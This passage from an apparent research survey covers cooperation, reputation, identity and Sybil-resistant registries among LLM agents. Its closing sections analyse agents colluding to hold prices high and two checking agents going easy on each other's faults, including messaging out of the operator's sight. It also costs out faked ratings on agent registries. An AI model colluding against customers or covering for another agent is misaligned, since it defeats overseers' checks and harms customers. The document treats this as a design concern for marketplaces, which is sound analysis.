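Agents can also use reputations to decide whom to deal with. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet for this purpose. Twenty agents, all using GPT-4o mini, start without any links. After two of them meet, each does the following:

1. It describes the other agent's reputation in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1, taking its earlier opinion into account. It also updates its view of its own reputation.
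2. It decides whether to form, keep or cut a link to the other agent. A link means that it is willing to deal with that agent again.
3. It may gossip about the other agent to a listener of its choice. The listener judges how credible the report is, partly from the gossiper's reputation. It then updates its own opinion and may cut its link to the agent in question.

A listener can't form a link to an agent it has only heard about. The language model makes each decision in response to a prompt, and no formula determines the scores or links.

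Ren and colleagues used three scenarios. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the second, residents decide whether to join a programme that saves electricity for the community but is inconvenient for them. In the third, an agent proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the proposer can then keep or break its promise.

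The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the runs Ren and colleagues illustrate, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad ones. In the investment scenario, one cluster eventually included every agent with a good reputation. Without the reputation system, agents formed few links in the Prisoner's Dilemma and linked indiscriminately in the electricity scenario, while in the investment scenario they formed loose clusters that fell apart as agents broke their promises.

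Gossip added only two to four percentage points, about the size of the margins of error. About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, so it contained few warnings. Agents seem to have cut off defectors mainly because of their own experience with them, which is closer to bilateral than to community enforcement.

### Did altruistic agents produce the result?

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet's population includes altruistic agents from the start. In all three scenarios, the prompts that Ren and colleagues published do describe ten agents as altruistic or devoted to their community, and the other ten as rational and self-interested.

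These descriptions can't explain the whole result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mixture of agents cooperated 9% of the time without reputations and gossip, and 93% of the time with the full system. Even if the ten altruists always cooperated, the self-interested agents must have done so about 86% of the time, assuming all agents played equally often.

It is less clear why the self-interested agents cooperated. They were prompted to rate others and themselves on "pro-sociality", meaning the inclination to help and cooperate. An agent may have cooperated because the prompt presented cooperation as desirable, rather than to avoid losing partners. Removing the reputations also removes these ratings, so comparing runs with and without reputations can't separate the two explanations. Ren and colleagues found similar results with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but changing the model doesn't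 separate the explanations either.

### Controlling what agents see

A platform might increase cooperation by choosing what its agents learn about each other. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a manager to make this choice. Twenty agents, all using Llama 3 70B, played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours for 20 steps. The network was random, with a 25% chance of a link between any two agents, so each had about five neighbours on average. An agent could cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others.

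The manager's reward was the agents' total payoff. After the first step, it chose one of three levels of information for each agent. At the lowest level, the agent saw only the result of its last game with a partner. The other two levels added long-run cooperation rates, either those of the agent and that partner or those of the agent and its neighbours as a group. Chen and colleagues compared the manager against fixed rules over ten runs.

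| Information | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the manager | 88% | 100% |
| Last result and neighbours' overall rate | 76% | 88% |
| Last result only | 62% | 80% |
| Last result and partner's own rate | 11% | 4% |

Cooperation can grow even if agents see only the last result. In separate tests, the model always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after only one agent had cooperated. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time. Two agents that have just defected therefore both cooperate in the next round about a quarter of the time, and once they do, they keep cooperating. This process depends only on the two agents and would work much the same on any network.

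Showing agents their partner's own record almost eliminated cooperation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer memory makes agents less forgiving. Early records were probably also poor, because agents cooperated only about half the time in the first step. The results agree with *CoopEval*, where richer records didn't help either, and conflict with the theoretical models in which better information supports more cooperation.

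The manager's success doesn't mean platforms should hide bad records. All the agents were copies of one model, and none was a persistent cheat. Hiding a persistent cheat's record could have exposed others to repeated losses. Owners who want their agents to avoid bad partners would also object to a manager that withholds information for the sake of the group.

### Changing the network itself

Few experiments with language models vary which agents are linked. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment that Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis had run with people. Han and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pretend to be human players in a game of about 15 rounds. Each agent made a single choice that applied to all its neighbours, and gave up 10 points per neighbour if it cooperated.

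The first test compared eight agents in a ring with eight agents that met at random. The benefit of cooperation was six times its cost. People cooperate more in the ring under these conditions, but GPT-4 cooperated more when agents met at random. GPT-3.5 failed to sustain cooperation in the ring, and its level of cooperation rose and fell from round to round.

In the second test, 25 agents sat in a circle and each had two, four or six neighbours. The benefit of cooperating was two, four or six times the cost. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every case. GPT-4 cooperated often with two neighbours, especially when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded two. It cooperated much less in denser networks, particularly when the ratio was no higher than the number of neighbours.

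This resembles the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for agents that copy successful neighbours. The similarity may be a coincidence, because GPT-4 chose its own action rather than copying anyone's strategy. It also had to give up 20 points to cooperate with two neighbours and 60 to cooperate with six, which might have discouraged cooperation.

A larger comparison found that network structure made little difference to cooperation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) took a large experiment done with people and repeated it with language-model agents on the same two networks. One was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with between two and 16 neighbours. Agents using Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time on the grid and 31% on the uneven network. People had cooperated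 37% and 41% of the time, so the structure had little effect on them either.

In networks with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation may depend more on which agents occupy those hubs. *NetworkGames* (2025) gives language-model agents different personalities and places them on regular, small-world and scale-free networks. In the scale-free networks, changing the personalities of the hubs, which make up less than 10% of the agents, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

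The table compares the designs on the features that matter in the insurance model of Bloch and colleagues.

| Study | Who deals with whom | What agents learn about others | Can they cut links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Ring-based networks, or random meetings | Neighbours' choices and points | No |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Grid or uneven network | Neighbours' choices and payoffs | No |
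| Chen and colleagues | Random network | What the manager shows them | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Links that agents form themselves | Their own dealings and gossip | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | New partners each time | Messages sent to everyone | There are none |

None of these experiments tests that model's prediction that cooperation often fails at intermediate density, and no other known experiment with language models does. The networks in the second test by Han and colleagues contained only 8%, 17% or 25% of all possible links. Their agents also couldn't gossip or exclude anyone, so a wider range of densities still would not have tested the mechanism behind the prediction.

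Researchers could also run the four-player comparison proposed above with language models instead of people, and most of the software already exists. RepuNet lets agents cut links, and ALIGN lets victims report cheats. Researchers would still have to fix the starting network, prevent agents from replacing lost links and limit how many links a report can travel.

### Other explanations for the results

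Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation as much as the mechanism under study. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence asking Llama 3 70B to imagine itself in the situation, its rate of cooperation on the first move rose from zero to about 50%. They kept the sentence because they expected some people to begin by trusting others. The manager therefore had some initial cooperation to build on, and it's unclear whether it would have succeeded without that cooperation.

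Models may also recognise the games. Chen and colleagues' prompt left out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" but labelled the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect" and used the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspect this is because the game is simple or common in training data. A model trained on text about reciprocity in this game might cooperate without working out what it would lose by defecting. If so, it might not cooperate in an unfamiliar negotiation over processor time, even with identical incentives.

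Most of the experiments use copies of a single model, which are likely to interpret messages alike and expect similar behaviour from one another. Agents with different owners will often use different models. *CoopEval* comes closest to this situation, and its results for reputation are much weaker than those of ALIGN or RepuNet. Its selection step then reduces the share of models that do badly, which makes the population more uniform.

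The games are also short. Judging by the scores in ALIGN, each agent appears to have had only four chances to help, although the game was supposed to have no fixed end. Repeated games in *CoopEval* last five rounds on average. Games this short can show whether an agent responds to the prospect of future dealings, but not whether cooperation recovers from occasional errors over hundreds of rounds or whether an agent will exploit a good reputation that took a long time to build.

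Different decision rules can produce similar overall rates of cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because its overall rate came closest to that of people. It also reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off. But cooperation rates on the grid varied much less among individual agents than among people, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of 17, and the agents responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random improved the match in some respects, but did not correct these responses. Someone deploying agents therefore needs to know how they react to a cheat, a false report or a lost partner, as well as how often they cooperate when none of these happens.

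## Identity, shared records and collusion among deployed agents

Players in the experiments above could not leave and return under a new identity, but the owner of a deployed agent may be able to re-register it easily under a new name. Apart from contagion, every punishment in the earlier models depends on agents recognising a cheat when they next meet it. A marketplace therefore needs a way to establish each agent's identity before it decides how widely to share reports or how long to keep records.

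### What newcomers pay for cheap names

In the insurance model of Bloch and colleagues, an agent's loss from cheating depends on $v_i'$, its expected payoff after the punishment. If a cheater can return under a new name, $v_i'$ is a newcomer's expected payoff. The others can then deter cheating only by treating all newcomers badly.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation suffers when agents can freely change their names. In their model, agents from a large population meet at random and play the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. In each period, a share $\alpha$ of the agents is permanently replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what any name has done. If names were permanent, agents could cooperate fully by refusing help only to partners that misbehaved in the previous period. If agents can change names,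 a cheat would come back as a newcomer and receive help.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer that meets an established agent always helps, and the established agent refuses with probability $q$ (not the $q$ of level-$q$ punishment). All other pairs help each other. If nobody makes mistakes, an established agent averages $1 + \alpha q$ per period, and a newcomer averages $1 - 2(1-\alpha)q$ in its first period. An established agent that cheats gains 1 today. If it is still active in the next period, which has probability $1 - \alpha$, it starts again as a newcomer. Cheating doesn't pay when

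$$1 \le (1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q.$$

If a share $\alpha$ = 10% of agents is replaced in each period, established agents must refuse to cooperate with newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses 0.05 on average in its first period, while an established agent gains 1.06. A newcomer loses more from a refusal than the established agent gains, so the population loses a share $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of the gains from full cooperation, or about 5%.

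| Agents replaced per period | How often established agents refuse newcomers | Share of gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 76% | 14.3% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and agents occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better than the one that imposes dues on newcomers. If agents never made mistakes, they could distrust newcomers only after a period in which someone had cheated. But in a large population someone errs in almost every period, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted. Starting newcomers on small deals wastes more than dues do, because no one else receives what the newcomers give up. These losses would be greatest in a marketplace where owners start an agent for one project and then retire it.

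An entry fee could replace the dues without destroying any value, because the money only changes hands. But a given sum matters more to some owners than to others. If 10% of agents leave per period and money matters only 1% as much to wealthy owners as to poor ones, the fee must be at least about 111 to stop a wealthy owner from cheating for a gain of 1. A lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10, so poor owners would stay away.

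Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each participant a single permanent identifier per marketplace. The intermediary can use a blind signature, a cryptographic method, to certify an identifier without learning which one it is. Agents refuse to help anyone without such an identifier, and newcomers who have one need not pay dues. However, the intermediary must be able to tell whether it has served an applicant before. Since anyone can copy a software agent, the applicant would have to be the agent's owner, and a company can still get a second identifier by setting up a subsidiary.

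A good record increases what an agent can steal, even where a new name is expensive. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, customers entrust more business to an agent with a better score and more evidence behind it. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 per period and can either earn a 5% fee (50) by working honestly or keep 60% of the money (600) by cheating. To remove the immediate gain from cheating entirely, the agent's deposit, which it forfeits if it steals, would have to be about 55% of the money entrusted to it. A smaller deposit is enough if the agent values its future business, but any deposit ties up money that honest agents could use elsewhere.

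An agent that cheats may not need a new name. If each period's feedback counts for 5% of the score, a theft rated zero lowers a score of 0.95 only to 0.90, and the agent keeps its long track record.

### False identities that praise one another

An owner that can create one new name can create thousands and have them rate each other. Computer scientists call such false identities Sybils, and they have great influence when ratings are simply averaged. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* finds that the contract behind ERC-8004, the public registry introduced earlier, accepts almost any number as a rating. The registry's most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

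Restricting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 stops this trick but not false praise. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 can raise its average to 90 with ten fake scores of 100. If the system uses the median instead, a cheat has to supply about half of all ratings, which is still affordable if each costs a fraction of a cent.

A score computed from trusted starting points depends on who vouches for the raters, not on how many there are. *EigenTrust* and *PowerTrust*, which *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes as classical systems for peer-to-peer networks, combine participants' ratings of their direct partners into global scores. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents, in which an agent inherits some standing from trusted agents that vouch for it, so false identities that vouch only for one another inherit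 none.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts another, and a customer can pay a seller only if enough unused trust leads from one to the other, directly or through other agents. Suppose the hospital and the laboratory each trust a dishonest seller with up to 10, and the seller creates a thousand names that trust each other with up to 1,000 each. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these names must still cross one of the two links from the hospital and the laboratory, so honest agents can lose at most 20 in total. The capacity of a group's outside links limits how much a group of false names can steal, just as it limited how much help a group could receive in the insurance model of Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl.

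A payment reserves trust along its path. Good or neutral feedback from the customer releases the trust, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. A dishonest buyer could therefore pay through honest agents and then leave bad feedback to destroy their trust in one another. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the number of links in a path. If the cap is four, each unit that dishonest buyers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most three units of trust between honest agents.

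In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, honest agents' possible losses stayed within the predicted limit. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is a lot for the agents studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, where the median agent received $0.70 in total on one blockchain.

The guarantee also assumes that the agents chosen as starting points are honest, and someone has to choose them. A new seller must buy its first link from one of these agents, which reintroduces the newcomer's dues. An agent can also still earn trust through honest work and then steal as much as it has earned.

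### Agents, models and owners

An AI agent can keep its name and become something else, because its owner can replace the underlying language model overnight. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that neither it nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, includes the model in an agent's signature. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that a change of model cancel earlier evidence about the agent and trigger new checks.

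An agent is harder to identify if it changes continually. *Governable Individuals* (2026) reviews existing ways to identify machines and finds none that defines an identity for an agent that keeps learning. A signature can prove where a program came from, but the agent soon differs from the signed program. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties an agent to both its operator and its exact program code, so the operator can't secretly substitute other code. But under such a scheme, even a harmless update produces a program with no record of its own.

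Whether a record should follow the agent, the model or the owner depends on what the record is for. To predict how an agent will behave, a partner needs to know the model version and preferably the agent's instructions. To deter cheating, the record must count against the owner, who profits from it. A record attached only to the model is a weak deterrent because thousands of owners may use the same model, and one who cheats would bear only a small part of the damage to the model's reputation. If the record is attached only to the agent's name, the owner can escape it by retiring the name.

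An owner's record matters more when the owner runs several copies of an agent. Suppose an owner runs two copies, each with its own partner, and that, as in the earlier example, each relationship is worth 0.9 and refusing a favour saves 1. With separate records, each copy refuses because it risks only 0.9. With a shared record, a refusal by either copy puts both relationships at risk, worth 1.8 in total, so the copies help. But if both receive requests at the same time, the owner can have both refuse, which saves 2 and loses 1.8. This is the same problem as a single agent that cheats all its partners at once.

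Holding owners to account requires knowing who they are. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving each agent credentials that identify its owner and state how long its delegated authority lasts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require making that identity public. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction yet has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating authority to them.

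Program code can sometimes replace a record of past actions. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Tennenholtz (2004) on agents that can read each other's source code before they act. If each agent cooperates only when its partner runs the same program, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. The agents would need proof that the code they read is the code that is running.

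### Registries and protocols in late 2026

A2A lets agents find each other, exchange messages and manage tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report that more than 100 technology companies support it. They also report that the x402 payment protocol processed over 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026. Neither protocol helps an agent judge whom to trust. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed its registries partly because A2A assumes that the two agents already trust each other.

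Ethereum's draft standard *ERC-8004* has one registry for identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Under the draft, an agent that accepts a task is expected to sign an authorisation for the customer to rate it. This would keep strangers from making false accusations, but an agent could block a customer's rating by not signing, and it could authorise ratings from false identities it had created. The contracts that went live in January 2026 don't require authorisation. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the owner's approved operators, and an owner can get around this rule by using a new account.

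*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet in use on any of those blockchains.

| Blockchain | Identities | With a valid file and a listed service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of pushing a score past 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
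| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Zhang and colleagues put the number of identities in blockchain-based agent markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. If the proportions in the table still hold, few of these are working agents.

The study flags reviewers whose accounts trace back to the same source of money. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since a company might fund accounts for unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels for many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The study didn't examine whether false ratings caused anyone to lose money.

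At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a task. The study recommends requiring such evidence and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. Proof of payment alone wouldn't stop an owner from paying one of its own accounts and getting the money back, minus a small fee. AgentValve avoids this weakness because payments among false names create no trust between those names and honest agents.

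The registry partly prevents the erasure of records that Pei found damaging. Customers can withdraw a rating, but the entry remains visible and is marked as withdrawn. However, the built-in average excludes withdrawn ratings, so an agent can still improve its score by persuading unhappy customers to withdraw theirs.

Each identity is a transferable token, so owners can also sell it together with its record, and a cheat could buy a good reputation instead of earning one. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis (2000) in which the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to protect it until the end.

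A newer proposal, ERC-8183, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. If the evaluator is independent, the customer can't profit by withholding payment. Ali and Miller found that buyers in a similar market have no reason to lie about sellers. If the customer controls the evaluator, both sides can cheat again.

### Four choices for a marketplace

The designer of a marketplace makes choices that correspond to quantities in the theory, though none matches exactly.

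| Choice | Quantity in the theory | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Who may deal with whom | The links, and so density and clustering | Agents can often replace a lost partner |
| How far reports travel | $q$ in level-$q$ punishment | The theory counts only true reports that agents act on |
| How long records last | The length of the punishment | After an update, an old record may describe a different model |
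| Whether a cheat can return | The payoff after punishment, $v_i'$ | Under a new name, this is a newcomer's payoff |

A marketplace could arrange its agents in cliques, but this does little to deter defection if an excluded agent can trade in another marketplace the same day. Restricting links is more useful where partners are scarce, for instance among owners of specialised data.

A public registry makes $q$ as large as possible. In the insurance model, patient agents can then sustain any connected network, so the pattern of links no longer affects enforcement. This holds only if agents trust the registry enough to drop a profitable partner because of what they read there. A marketplace full of false ratings may work as if $q$ were zero, even if its record is public.

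Records must last long enough for agents to lose more from exclusion than they gain by not cooperating. In the favour example, an agent that would permanently lose two relationships by refusing would lose 1.8. If its record is cleared after a fixed time and both partners return, the exclusion must last at least eight periods for the loss to exceed the 1 it saves by refusing. If each change of model cleared the whole record, an agent whose owner changed its model every five periods would still gain by refusing. The marketplace could instead let evidence about quality expire with the model and keep broken promises on the owner's record.

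### Cooperation against customers and overseers

Cooperation in these models need not benefit anyone outside the group. Researchers who classify the risks of multi-agent systems list collusion as a separate type of failure, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

Suppose two agents sell the same service, agree on a high price and share the profit equally. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit for one period, and then both sell at cost. The agreement lasts if their discount factor is at least 1/2. With $n$ sellers the threshold is $1 - 1/n$, which is 3/4 for four sellers. As in the donation game, sellers keep to the agreement because they will meet again, can see what the others do and can punish them.

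Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in laboratory simulations. They also cite evidence from Germany's petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Some researchers think that the algorithms test too few alternatives and stop trying low prices before they learn that undercutting is profitable, in which case they may not be reasoning about punishment. In a study of trading algorithms that Hadfield and Koh discuss, collusion appeared even though the algorithms could observe one another only through market prices. If too little experimentation is the cause, making the algorithms experiment more could restore competition, but hiding information from them may not.

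Language models can read about punishment and plan for it. In *CoopEval*, repetition made them far more cooperative, and sellers in the same market also interact repeatedly. Hadfield and Koh add that a company supplying agents to rival firms could profit from selling agents that are good at keeping prices high, and the rivals would not need to communicate.

Agents can also cooperate against the people who supervise them. Suppose an operator has two agents check each other's work. A checker that overlooks a fault takes on a risk of being caught, equivalent to a loss of $c$, and saves the other agent a penalty worth $b$. This is the donation game again, so mutual leniency can last when the discount factor is at least $c/b$. Drawing checkers at random from a large pool makes the same two less likely to meet again, but this helps less if the agents can tell each other who has been lenient. An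 operator that relies on keeping agents apart therefore has to check that they have no other way to exchange messages.

### Reports that deter cheating and reports that help collusion

Faster reports make agreements easier to enforce, whether those agreements protect customers or exploit them. Suppose that breaking an agreement brings an agent $R$ times its normal profit in every period until the others find out, which takes $T$ periods, and nothing afterwards. The agent keeps the agreement when

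$$\delta^T \ge 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

When four sellers share a market equally, one that undercuts the others can quadruple its profit, so $R = 4$. With a discount factor of 0.99, their price agreement survives if the others discover undercutting within 28 periods. A seller that can double its profit by cheating customers has $R = 2$ and stays honest if customers find out within 68 periods. A marketplace that publishes its records after 40 periods would therefore break up the cartel and still deter the second seller from cheating.

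The delay stops collusion without encouraging theft only because undercutting is more tempting here than cheating customers. The agent that could steal 600 instead of earning 50 has $R = 12$, so deterring theft requires customers to find out within eight periods. Any delay long enough to stop the four sellers from colluding would encourage this agent to steal.

It may be better to separate the reports by content. Customers need to know whether a seller delivered, while a cartel needs to know what its members charged and who they sold to. A registry could publish delivery records and withhold prices and buyers' identities. Withholding prices is difficult if payments go through a public blockchain, where rivals can look up the amounts. Rivals could also pose as customers and ask for prices, which takes little effort if new identities are easy to create.

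Permanent names prevent a dishonest seller from returning as a newcomer, but they also help cartels by preventing a member from secretly undercutting the others under a second name. A marketplace could tell an intermediary or regulator who owns each agent and give sellers a separate identifier for each market, so that rivals can't easily punish a seller in one market for what it did in another.

Agents that report faults to an overseer need protection from retaliation by other agents. Publishing the reporter's name makes retaliation easier, but anonymous reports are easier to fake. An intermediary could confirm that the reporter took part in the deal and publish the report without a name, but everyone would then depend on the intermediary's honesty.
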